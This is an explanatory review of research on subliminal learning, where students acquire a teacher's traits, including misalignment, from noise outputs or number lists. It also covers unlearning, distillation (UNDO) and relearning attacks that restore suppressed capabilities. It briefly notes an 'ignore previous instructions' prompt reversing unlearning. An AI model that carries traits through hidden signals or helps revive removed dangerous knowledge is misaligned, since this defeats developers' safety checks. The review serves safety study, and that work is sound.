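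A student trained on a teacher's auxiliary outputs can acquire traits specific to that teacher, including its systematic mistakes. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on scrambled labels, for instance with every digit's label replaced by the next one. Students trained on these teachers' auxiliary outputs reproduced the scrambled labels at rates above chance. A general improvement in processing images would not produce these mistakes.

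### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that this kind of transfer should occur when a student and teacher share starting weights and the student takes one small training step. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) write out the argument for the digit network in *Learning Through Noise*.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and let $d$ be the change that training makes to the teacher's weights. For a given noise image, let $f_0$ be the auxiliary outputs at the start and $J$ the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each output changes as each weight changes. If $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs after training are approximately

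$$f_T \approx f_0 + J d$$

The student still produces $f_0$. Its loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, and the gradient of that loss at the starting weights is

$$J^\top (f_0 - f_T) \approx -J^\top J d$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a step size $\eta$, the student's first change is

$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^\top J d$$

To see whether this points towards the teacher, take the inner product with $d$:

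$$d^\top \Delta \approx \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the noise image was and whatever the outputs stand for. The result also holds when averaging over many images, and when using KL divergence instead of squared error.

Suppose, for example, that a network has two weights and one auxiliary output, which equals their sum. The teacher's training raises the first weight by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.01, so the output rises by 0.02. Nothing in that number indicates which weight changed, and gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, by $0.02\eta$. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the inner product is

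$$\eta\,(0.03 \times 0.02 - 0.01 \times 0.02) = 0.0004\,\eta$$

which is $\eta$ times the square of 0.02. If the teacher had raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, its output would not have changed and the student would not have moved at all. More outputs and more noise images reveal other combinations of the weights, so less of the teacher's change goes unnoticed.

Moving towards the teacher's weights makes the student better at digits if the teacher's own change was one small gradient step, $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L$, where $L$ is the loss on real digits and $\varepsilon$ the teacher's step size. The student's step then changes that loss by about

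$$\nabla L^\top \Delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, d^\top \Delta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon} \lVert J d \rVert^2$$

which is negative or zero.

The proof doesn't establish how large the effect is. It also covers only a single step, while real students take hundreds and real teachers move far from their starting weights. Finally, it requires the student and teacher to share an initialization. A student that starts from different weights has different initial outputs $f_S$ and its own Jacobian $J_S$, so its first step is proportional to $J_S^\top (f_T - f_S)$. Most of the difference $f_T - f_S$ may have nothing to do with the teacher's training, and the step's inner product with $d$ can have either sign.

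### Predicting the size of the effect

Madl asked whether anyone could predict the amount of transfer before training the student. The predictor, which Madl calls coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's total change $d$. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-weight example it is 0.45.

Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the students' eventual digit accuracy. The squared length in the proof, computed for a teacher's change of standard size, had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10), and the length of the first step had a weak negative one (−0.36). Noise with a strong constant component, which makes the whole image lighter or darker, produces a large step that is mostly irrelevant to what the teacher learned.

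A stronger test used five new kinds of noise, with the predictions fixed in advance. Madl had expected little transfer from high-frequency noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, because digits seemed too smooth to resemble it. This noise had a coverage of 0.056, from which the fitted curve predicted 81.5 percent accuracy, and the student reached 82.5 percent. A cosine of 0.056 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, so a student can become capable even when its first step is almost at right angles to the teacher's change.

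Li and colleagues report that random noise works better than real digits as training input for the student, contrary to the usual assumption that data far removed from a subject should transmit less of it. They argue that digit images vary in relatively few ways, so they exercise only part of the network, while noise exercises all of it. Images of digits with their pixels shuffled did worse than intact ones.

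The number of auxiliary outputs and the number of noise images both limit how much the student learns from the teacher. Brockers and colleagues varied them separately, with 20 runs for each setting. A student with a single auxiliary output reached about 83 percent accuracy with enough noise images, although accuracy fell again beyond a certain number. With only 1,000 images per pass, accuracy levelled off at about 29 percent as outputs were added. One number per image can therefore transfer most of a ten-way classification skill, because the output for each new image depends on a different combination of the weights.

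*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports that accuracy levelled off at about 92.6 percent once there were half as many auxiliary outputs as units in each hidden layer. Language models have 6 to 32 times as many outputs as hidden units, so they may not face this limit, though Chauhan and Shah warn that their argument comes from a much simpler network.

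### Alignment over many steps

Kitkana and Arora trained the student for about 300 steps. At each step they compared the direction that best improves imitation on noise with the direction that best improves digit classification, computed from real digits that the student did not train on. The two directions had a positive inner product on 78 percent of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, an angle of 89.6 degrees. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the student's digit loss also fell fastest.

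An association this weak might be incidental, so Kitkana and Arora tried removing it. Whenever the two directions agreed, they subtracted the part of the student's step that pointed towards better digit classification. The student still learned to match the auxiliary logits with no visible slowdown, but its digit accuracy fell from 55.3 to 10.1 percent. At the average cosine, the removed part is less than 1 percent of the step's length.

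This is good evidence that the small overlap causes the transfer, though the test is somewhat one-sided. It removes the helpful part on the 78 percent of steps where the directions agree and leaves the harmful part on the rest. The student's digit loss rose markedly as a result, so the intervention did more than stop the transfer. A fairer test would remove the overlap at every step, whether or not the directions agree.

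Weakening the overlap had little effect. Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training, a defence that keeps the student's outputs close to the untrained network's early on, then gradually relaxes this constraint. Alignment fell during the first pass through the data, but accuracy still reached 49.0 percent by the end.

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the effect survives. They split the change in the student's digit logits at each step into three parts. The first has the same never-negative form as in the one-step proof, the second arises because the Jacobian drifts as the weights change, and the third arises because the teacher also learned from many other images. If the second and third parts behave like random noise with an average of zero, they cancel out over hundreds of steps while the first accumulates. The zero average is an assumption, but the measurements fit it. Over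 1,500 steps, the student's updates were noisy but persistently pointed towards better digit classification, while those of a student with different starting weights showed almost no tendency either way.

### Teachers that move too far

The proof assumes that the teacher has changed only slightly. Madl found that the approximation weakens as the teacher trains longer. The cosine similarity between the student's actual first step and the step the formula predicts fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

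Chauhan and Shah extended this by varying the teacher's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps, while keeping the students' training the same.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The best teacher produced a rather poor student, and a teacher with 94.8 percent accuracy passed on nothing. A weak teacher whose weights had stayed close to their starting values produced a far better student.

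Chauhan and Shah argue that the teacher's auxiliary logits still contained information about the digits, but the student could not use it. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits. They estimate that the auxiliary logits of the 94.8 percent teacher contained 1.79 bits about which digit was in the image, compared with 1.84 bits for a teacher whose students reached 54 percent. However, they measured this on real digits, while the student was trained on the teacher's outputs for noise, so the estimates don't show how much of this information was in the student's training data.

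### Which layers have to change

The student's ten digit logits come from an output layer that received no training, so any improvement must come from the hidden layers. Li and colleagues confirmed this by freezing parts of the network. With the output layers frozen and only the hidden layer trainable, the student still reached 73.1 percent. With the hidden layer frozen, nothing between the pixels and the digit logits could change, so the student stayed at its untrained 8.4 percent.

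Chauhan and Shah's network has two hidden layers. Freezing the weights between the pixels and the first hidden layer reduced accuracy from 42.3 to 15.2 percent. Freezing the output layer reduced it only to 38.2 percent, which is within the variation between runs. They conclude that the student learns mainly by adjusting how it processes the image until its hidden activity resembles the teacher's. But the first layer has about 60 percent of the network's weights and the output layer about 1 percent, so freezing the first layer would probably impair any kind of learning more than freezing the output layer.

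The output layer still matters because the two networks share it as a fixed reference. Accuracy fell from 64.3 to 9.3 percent when Chauhan and Shah gave the student a new random output layer, and to 38.0 percent when they replaced only the part that produces the auxiliary logits. Brockers and colleagues found that a student with new random weights for its digit logits never rose above chance, however many auxiliary outputs it had. Such a student cannot turn the activity of its hidden layers into the right digits, even if those layers match the teacher's perfectly.

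The two starting accuracies in these tests, 42.3 and 64.3 percent, appear to come from the same set-up. Chauhan and Shah attribute the gap to different random seeds, but the gap is much larger than the spread they report within either group of five runs. Comparisons within a group are therefore safer than comparisons between groups.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) rules out the possibility that the student learns to recognise digits through a steering vector alone. A steering vector is a direction added to a network's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. Adjusting a layer's biases adds one such vector, the same for every input. A student that could change only its biases stayed near 10 percent accuracy. Recognising digits evidently requires changing how the network responds to different images, which a constant shift can't do.

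### Between shared and unrelated starting weights

Chauhan and Shah also tried 14 steps between identical and unrelated starting weights. They took the student's starting weights, added a fixed random disturbance multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1.5, and started the teacher from the result. Accuracy declined smoothly as the factor grew, with no sudden drop when the weights first differed. A student may therefore inherit something from a teacher whose starting weights are only similar to its own.

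They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the two networks were internally. CKA compares how the networks' hidden activations arrange the same images, and equals 1 if the arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. CKA and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 16 settings. Transfer had fallen by about half at a CKA of 0.85 and was absent below about 0.70.

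The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because any two quantities that fall steadily as the disturbance grows will be strongly correlated. In the learning-rate experiment, transfer had already fallen to chance at a CKA of 0.89, whereas students in the present experiment still learned a good deal at that value. CKA may therefore be useful for comparing similar set-ups, but a fixed threshold would be unreliable even for these small networks.

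Combining teachers also weakens the effect. A student reached 64.3 percent when it matched the auxiliary logits of one teacher, 34.8 percent when it matched the average from two teachers with unrelated starting weights, and 19.8 percent with five. Each teacher's auxiliary logits reflect its own random weights, so the average doesn't correspond to any single network that the student could move towards.

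Identical starting weights do not guarantee transfer either. Brockers and colleagues gave teacher and student the same weights and widened the last hidden layer. The teachers remained accurate, but beyond a certain width the students' accuracy collapsed, mainly because random fluctuations in training moved the student's auxiliary output layer away from the teacher's. Freezing that layer made the decline much slower. Students with new random hidden layers could still learn digits from noise if they kept the teacher's original output layers and had enough auxiliary outputs. In these small networks, transfer therefore requires compatible output layers but does not strictly require a fully shared initialization.

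## A suppressed capability: unlearning followed by distillation

The digit students acquired an ability that nobody meant to teach them. But developers of language models often want a student that lacks some ability its teacher has. A company might want to release a model that helps with chemistry homework but can't give useful information about nerve agents. If the model learned about both from the same training text, the company has to remove the knowledge of nerve agents afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

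Most unlearning methods briefly train a model further on a retain set, which contains examples of the skills to keep, and a forget set, which contains examples of the skills to remove. But a model can stop showing an ability without losing it. In *DUET* (2026), a prefix placed before each question cut a model's score on questions about Harry Potter from 39.99 to 4.52, and a prompt that told the model to ignore previous instructions brought it back to 37.62. Unlearning by training changes the model's weights, which a prefix does not, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse current methods.

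Lee and colleagues judge a method by a relearning test, in which they train the model briefly on the forget set and measure how fast the ability returns. Any model will learn Korean from enough Korean text, so they compare the unlearned model's speed with that of an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the forbidden material. If the unlearned model relearns no faster than the oracle, its earlier training on that material gives it no advantage.

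### Korean and multiplication

In the language setting, Lee and colleagues set out to remove a model's ability in Korean. They built a reference model with 100 million weights, following the design of Google's Gemma 2, and trained it on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. They trained the oracle, which had the same design, on only the English text.

In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters, and the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The training text, about 100 million tokens, mixed ordinary English with equations and short word problems. The numbers ran from 1 to 50 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 20 for multiplication and division, and every division had a whole-number answer. The oracle's training text replaced the multiplication and division with more English.

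These models are very small, but Lee and colleagues could build a true oracle for them. Doing the same for a commercial model would require repeating its pretraining on perfectly filtered text.

Each relearning test lasted 500 steps. The language test used about 8 million tokens of Korean, under 1 percent of what the reference model had trained on. The arithmetic test used about 2 million tokens, again mixed with English. Lee and colleagues repeated every test at ten learning rates and, at each point, counted only the run that had recovered the most capability. An attacker could also try several learning rates, so a method should not be considered robust just because it resists a badly chosen one. The attack is strong enough that even the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50 percent accuracy on them.

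### Two students with the same outputs

Before distilling any unlearned model, Lee and colleagues tested how much perfectly correcting a model's outputs could achieve. They trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities for every token on both English and Korean text. One student was the reference model, which already knew Korean, and the other had the same architecture but started with random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero.

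The oracle predicts Korean badly, so both students learned to predict it just as badly. The Korean text served only as input. At each position, the students were trained to match the oracle's probabilities for the next token, regardless of which token actually came next.

During relearning, the student that had started as the reference model recovered Korean rapidly, while the randomly initialized student relearned it at close to the oracle's slow rate. Multiplication and division showed the same pattern, which held at every learning rate, including the one at which relearning was most successful.

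This is a very clean demonstration of a latent capability. The two students' answers matched closely, though not exactly, so comparing them would have given little reason to expect that one was much closer to speaking Korean. The students differed in their starting weights. Training tends to settle near its starting point, so when a model that can speak Korean is trained to answer as if it couldn't, the training presumably leaves most of the machinery for processing Korean in place and changes only how the results become predictions. Lee and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check this, but the rapid relearning is consistent with it.

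### Distilling an unlearned teacher

A developer who had an oracle would just release it, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. They tried three ways of making the unlearned model.

Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

where both terms are the usual next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Training therefore makes the model better at the retain set and worse at the forget set. Maximizing Entropy, or MaxEnt, replaces the second term with a KL divergence that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability whenever it meets forbidden material. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activations. It pushes them in a random direction on forget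 examples and holds them near their original values on retain examples.

Judged by its outputs, MaxEnt worked almost perfectly in the language setting. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99, while the loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the roughly 12.45 that uniform guessing would give over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss above 30, which means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability below one in ten trillion. That is much worse than uniform guessing, and arguably less safe to imitate, because a teacher that gives the correct token an unusually low probability could in principle reveal which token it is. RMU did more damage to English. At the gentlest of eight learning rates, the English loss rose to 5.46 and the Korean loss only to 7.27.

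Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. The students learned to match their teachers' full probabilities on all the pretraining text, including the Korean, for as many steps as pretraining had taken. In both settings and with all three methods, the students relearned the suppressed capability considerably more slowly than their teachers did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

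In arithmetic, the student distilled from the RMU teacher was the weakest. Before unlearning, the reference model answered 87.5 percent of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 86.8 percent of multiplication and division problems. These scores fell to 80 and 1.3 percent after MaxEnt, and to 62 and 6.8 percent after RMU, so the RMU teacher was worse both at retaining addition and subtraction and at forgetting multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student's robustness can depend on the teacher's balance between retaining and forgetting. A teacher that still gets 6.8 percent of the forbidden problems right probably also gives raised probabilities to correct answers it does not choose, and logit distillation trains the student on all of those probabilities. But one poor teacher is not enough to establish whether this weakened the student, because the RMU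 teacher had also retained less of the addition and subtraction ability.

Korean failed to pass to the student because the teacher had stopped displaying it and the student had no Korean of its own. Both conditions were necessary. In the oracle experiment, a student that kept the old weights kept the capability, even though its teacher no longer displayed it. A fresh student of the original reference model would have learned Korean just as it learned English. Most of the usual limits on distillation were absent, so a narrow bottleneck does not explain these results. The students saw the teacher's complete probabilities over all the original text, including text on the forbidden subject. They were as large as their teachers, so they did not lack capacity. They also learned English, or addition, from the same teachers by the same procedure.

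Random weights also prevent a student from picking up a skill from meaningless outputs the way the digit students did, because that depended on the student sharing weights with its teacher.

### Damaging the weights by degrees

Starting again from random weights costs about as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for something in between, and called it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It begins with a suppressed model, makes a damaged copy, and distils the suppressed model into the copy until the copy works again. The damage follows

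$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind that engineers use to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise that comes in. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give

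$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$$

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and when both settings are 1 the student is a new network. Distillation stops when the student recovers 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retained skills, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

To compare settings, Lee and colleagues put robustness on a scale from 0, for a model that only went through unlearning, to 1, for a model trained on filtered data. If these two models perform at levels $u$ and $f$ on the forbidden task after the relearning test, an UNDO model that performs at level $s$ scores

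$$\frac{u - s}{u - f}$$

For example, if the first model returned to 80 percent accuracy and the second reached 50 percent, an UNDO model that reached 65 percent would score 0.5.

With MaxEnt teachers, more damage made the student more robust but lengthened the repair. For Korean this trade-off was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for meaningful gains. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the repair used about 35 percent of the pretraining text for Korean and about 20 percent for arithmetic. The strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels on only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step requires forbidden material to be identified. Lee and colleagues repeat these figures in the later NeurIPS version.

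Getting half of the robustness still takes about 30 percent of the compute of training from scratch, which is an enormous amount for a frontier model. The figures may be somewhat pessimistic, since distillation usually takes much less compute than pretraining, and here it took about as much. The small models had been trained only briefly, so distillation could not save much.

The noise mattered less than the name suggests. Changing $\beta$ had little effect at most values of $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding any noise also worked. This is slightly puzzling, because shrinking alone destroys no information, since dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$ would restore the suppressed model exactly. Korean must therefore be lost during the repair, when the student relearns English starting from a network that no longer works. Each training step is probably larger relative to the shrunken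 weights, and nothing in the process preserves whatever served only Korean.

Lee and colleagues also tested two methods other researchers had designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization finds weights for which nearby values give similar outputs, so that a small change does not restore the ability. Representation Noising scrambles the model's internal representation of forbidden material. Both methods generally deteriorated under the longer relearning tests, and UNDO resisted relearning better in both settings.

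### A model that somebody else trained

The results are less convincing on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained Google model with about 2 billion weights. The aim was to remove the knowledge tested by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity stand in for dangerous information. Lee and colleagues applied MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, and repaired the model by distillation. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the repaired models scored on average 4.88 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability.

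Stronger damage was out of the question:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent. The setting that Lee and colleagues used for their main comparisons on the small models left Gemma with no measurable knowledge.

They attribute this to undertraining. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, which is 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion on which Google had trained the model, and they did not have Google's original text. They expect that an AI company, with its own data and far more computing power, would avoid this problem. That is reasonable, but they have not tested it. Repairing Gemma with 35 percent of its pretraining text would take 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used. The actual requirement may be much lower, since Google trained Gemma on hundreds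 of tokens per weight, while the small language model was trained on only 20.

The loss of general ability also complicates the relearning results. A damaged model may be slow to relearn biology partly because it is slow to learn anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related point that a model whose usefulness has collapsed is not meaningfully robust. This is less of a worry for the small models, because their students trained until they had recovered nearly all of the teacher's retained performance or completed a full pass through the data.

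### Filtering by another name?

One commenter doubted that unlearning followed by distillation differs from filtering the data. On this view, a model unlearned with RMU behaves roughly like a program that produces noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. Distilling such a model amounts to running a harmfulness classifier over the pretraining text and training the student only on what passes. A developer could instead train an explicit classifier on the same few labelled examples, use it to label the rest of the text, and get much the same student. Needing few labelled examples would then not be an advantage specific to unlearning.

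Lee's team replied that a classifier inspects the text, whereas the student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal forbidden knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has laboratories in Basel and Lyon, and a filter removes every sentence that mentions Lyon. The filter would keep the sentence "The company has a laboratory in Basel." But an unaltered teacher would still give Lyon a high probability as the last word, so the student would learn about both laboratories.

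*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) gives an example of such a leak. Teachers learned random labels for random inputs, which they could only memorize, and students then trained on the teachers' outputs for some of the examples. In the simplest case, the teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the input's entries. If there are 100 weights, the teacher's logits on 100 independent inputs give 100 equations in 100 unknowns, so the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce the teacher's answers on every example it never saw.

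The commenter replied that if the unlearned model is practically identical to the original on harmless text, it will leak Lyon too. That depends on how much unlearning changes the small probabilities on text that is not itself forbidden, and neither side had measured that.

The limited evidence comes from preliminary runs by the same team and suggests that the subject matters more than the method. Filtering the distillation text worked for Korean, which shares hardly any contexts with English. It failed on a collection of short children's stories, where the student did well on the forbidden material even though the filter had removed it. Unlearning also failed on the stories. When the team removed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the result, the student was still vulnerable to relearning. Korean is therefore close to the easiest possible case. Dangerous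 biology is mixed up with ordinary biology much as trees are mixed up with stories, so there is reason to expect the method to work less well there than the language results suggest.

Unlearning followed by distillation still has a practical advantage over filtered pretraining. A developer can test many versions of the unlearned teacher and pay for distillation only when satisfied with one. With filtered pretraining, the developer can't see the effect of a bad filter until they have paid for the training run.

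### Can robust unlearning be cheap?

Bruce Lee, the first author, argues in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many behaviours rather than storing each ability separately. Removing an ability properly would mean rebuilding the structure that supports it, which takes compute in proportion to how much has to change. Methods that use little compute leave that structure in place and only disconnect it from the outputs, so a little fine-tuning reconnects it. Lee suspects that no such method will ever withstand a determined attacker. On this account, heavy damage to the weights is necessary but not sufficient, since the ability may survive the damage or return during the repair. Lee also hopes that distillation into fresh weights could help clean up a model with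 hidden bad aims.

The experiments show that matching the right outputs does not remove the ability, and that some existing methods that go beyond the outputs also fail. They fall well short of showing that every possible method must fail, but later evidence is not encouraging. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against relearning on WMDP's biology material and found that none could prevent it when enough learning rates were tried.

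Some newer results point partly the other way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step to existing methods that lowers the accuracy a model regains on three test sets and leaves its MMLU score about the same, though the ability still comes back to some extent. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that moving far from the original weights does not by itself make a model robust. The changes should fall on the weights that matter for the forgotten subject and spare those that matter for everything else. UNDO instead shrinks every weight by the same factor. A version that targeted the right weights might need a much shorter repair, provided that someone can find them. That seems feasible for a single fact, but Lee's picture of shared structure suggests it would be much harder for a broad skill such as deception, which draws on many other skills.

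Another option is to plan for removal before training begins. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers what a model learns about the forbidden subject into a reserved set of weights, which a developer can later remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less harm to other knowledge than data filtering did. The drawback is that the developer must know in advance what to remove.

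Filtered pretraining may not be the right gold standard for these comparisons. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about a billion weights on text from which they had removed the most medical fifth. For some of these models, they also took one step after every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. They then fine-tuned the models on biomedical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took about 100,000 tokens for the model with filtering alone, 150,000 with RMU added, and 2.09 million with suppression throughout pretraining, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General performance hardly suffered, although performance on biology fell somewhat.

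The filtered model needed just 100,000 tokens to catch up, evidently because the remaining four fifths of the text had already taught it nearly everything it needed. A model trained only on English, by contrast, has to learn Korean almost from nothing, so matching an oracle is a much stronger guarantee for some subjects than for others. Slow relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that the speed of relearning does not always track the amount of information removed. Fine-tuning equal to about 0.01 percent of pretraining was enough to overcome even the most resistant of Glarou and Jaggi's models.

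## A preference carried by number sequences

Lee and colleagues kept their students from learning Korean by starting them from random weights and using teachers that no longer displayed it. Cloud and colleagues, who had a network learn to read digits from noise, ran their main experiments on language models that started from the same weights as their teachers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (first released in 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), they report that such a student can pick up its teacher's liking for owls from lists of numbers alone.

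### From owls to numbers and back

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's messages, telling it that it loves owls. The experimenters ask it to continue lists of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher continues the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The experimenters throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, and then ask it in fifty different ways to name its favourite animal.

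Students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same one 12 percent of the time. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) cites an increase of 48 percentage points for owls alone. Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

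Cloud and colleagues also tested a teacher that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, so that it gave harmful answers on many subjects. Before training the student, they removed badly formatted answers and numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful outputs.

Transfer occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. This fits the proof that one training step of imitation never moves a student away from its teacher. But the proof doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment. It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed slightly, while the owl teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

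### What the numbers contain

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, supply an argument that does cover a prompted teacher. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's system prompt and $x$ a request for numbers. If we give the untrained model some other system prompt $s$ and measure how badly it predicts the teacher's answers, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \parallel p(\cdot \mid x, s)\bigr)$$

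where $H$ is the average randomness of the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on $s$. The divergence is zero when $s$ equals $s^*$, so no prompt fits the data better than the one that produced them. Under mild conditions no other prompt fits equally well. In principle, then, the numbers identify the owl prompt, at least with unlimited data and no filtering.

Hu and colleagues also recovered such prompts in practice. They generated 10,000 answers from each of four animal-loving versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, and searched for the system prompt that made the answers most probable. In 18 of 20 runs the recovered prompt named the right animal, even though the lists look random to a person. The loss on held-out answers was 0.516 with the model's default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the true ones. If these are averages per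 token, as is usual, the animal prompt shifts the teacher's probabilities by about 0.1 nats per token, a hundred times the shift in the earlier arithmetic.

The search also identified the animal in some datasets that had not given the student the preference. In those cases, the data contained the trait, but the student did not learn it in training. Hu and colleagues changed that training by either adding extra tokens to the student's system prompt or training only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each change strengthened transfer, even in models that had shown none.

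### Entangled tokens

None of this says how a student that learns to write certain numbers comes to prefer owls. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the tokens themselves are linked. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its last hidden vector $h$ by a vector $u_v$ that belongs to the token:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot h$$

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while $h$ has only a few thousand entries, so the token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" have the same length and a cosine of 0.1, a change in $h$ along the "owl" vector that raises the logit of "owl" by 5 also raises the logit of "087" by 0.5. This multiplies the odds of "087" relative to an unaffected token by about 1.65. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

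On this account, the owl prompt raises the probability of "owl" and, through the overlap, of "087". The teacher therefore writes "087" slightly more often. The student learns to do so too, and the same overlap makes it more likely to say "owl".

A prompt can produce such a preference without any training. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23, its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 percent. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers had worked for 7. The two methods shared several successes (bear, cat, penguin) and failures (bull, dog, lion). For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's dataset than in the others.

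Readers of *It's Owl in the Numbers* on the LessWrong forum pointed out that the post never measured the overlap between the token vectors. One added that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02, so the limited number of dimensions doesn't by itself force much overlap, although training might create it.

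Other results suggest that entanglement is at most a small part of the explanation. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for owls write only tokens with a probability above 5 percent. The student's rate of naming owls fell from 60 to about 28 percent, which suggests that more probable tokens carry much of the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, which excludes rare tokens.

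*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait. The students still acquired it. Blank and colleagues also argue that if training merely raised the logit of "cat", the student should say "cat" even when asked for its least favourite animal, but it never does. The student seems to acquire something more like a preference than a general tendency to say "cat".

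In a controlled experiment by Madl, entangled tokens were necessary and sufficient to carry a preference for a digit. But the effect was small in number sequences sampled from the teacher, and Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is what mainly carries preferences there.

### Positions where teachers diverge

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different favourites would continue differently. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and a dog-loving teacher both begin with 654 and 82, but then the first most likely writes a 3 and the second a 7. Only that last digit can show a student which animal the teacher prefers.

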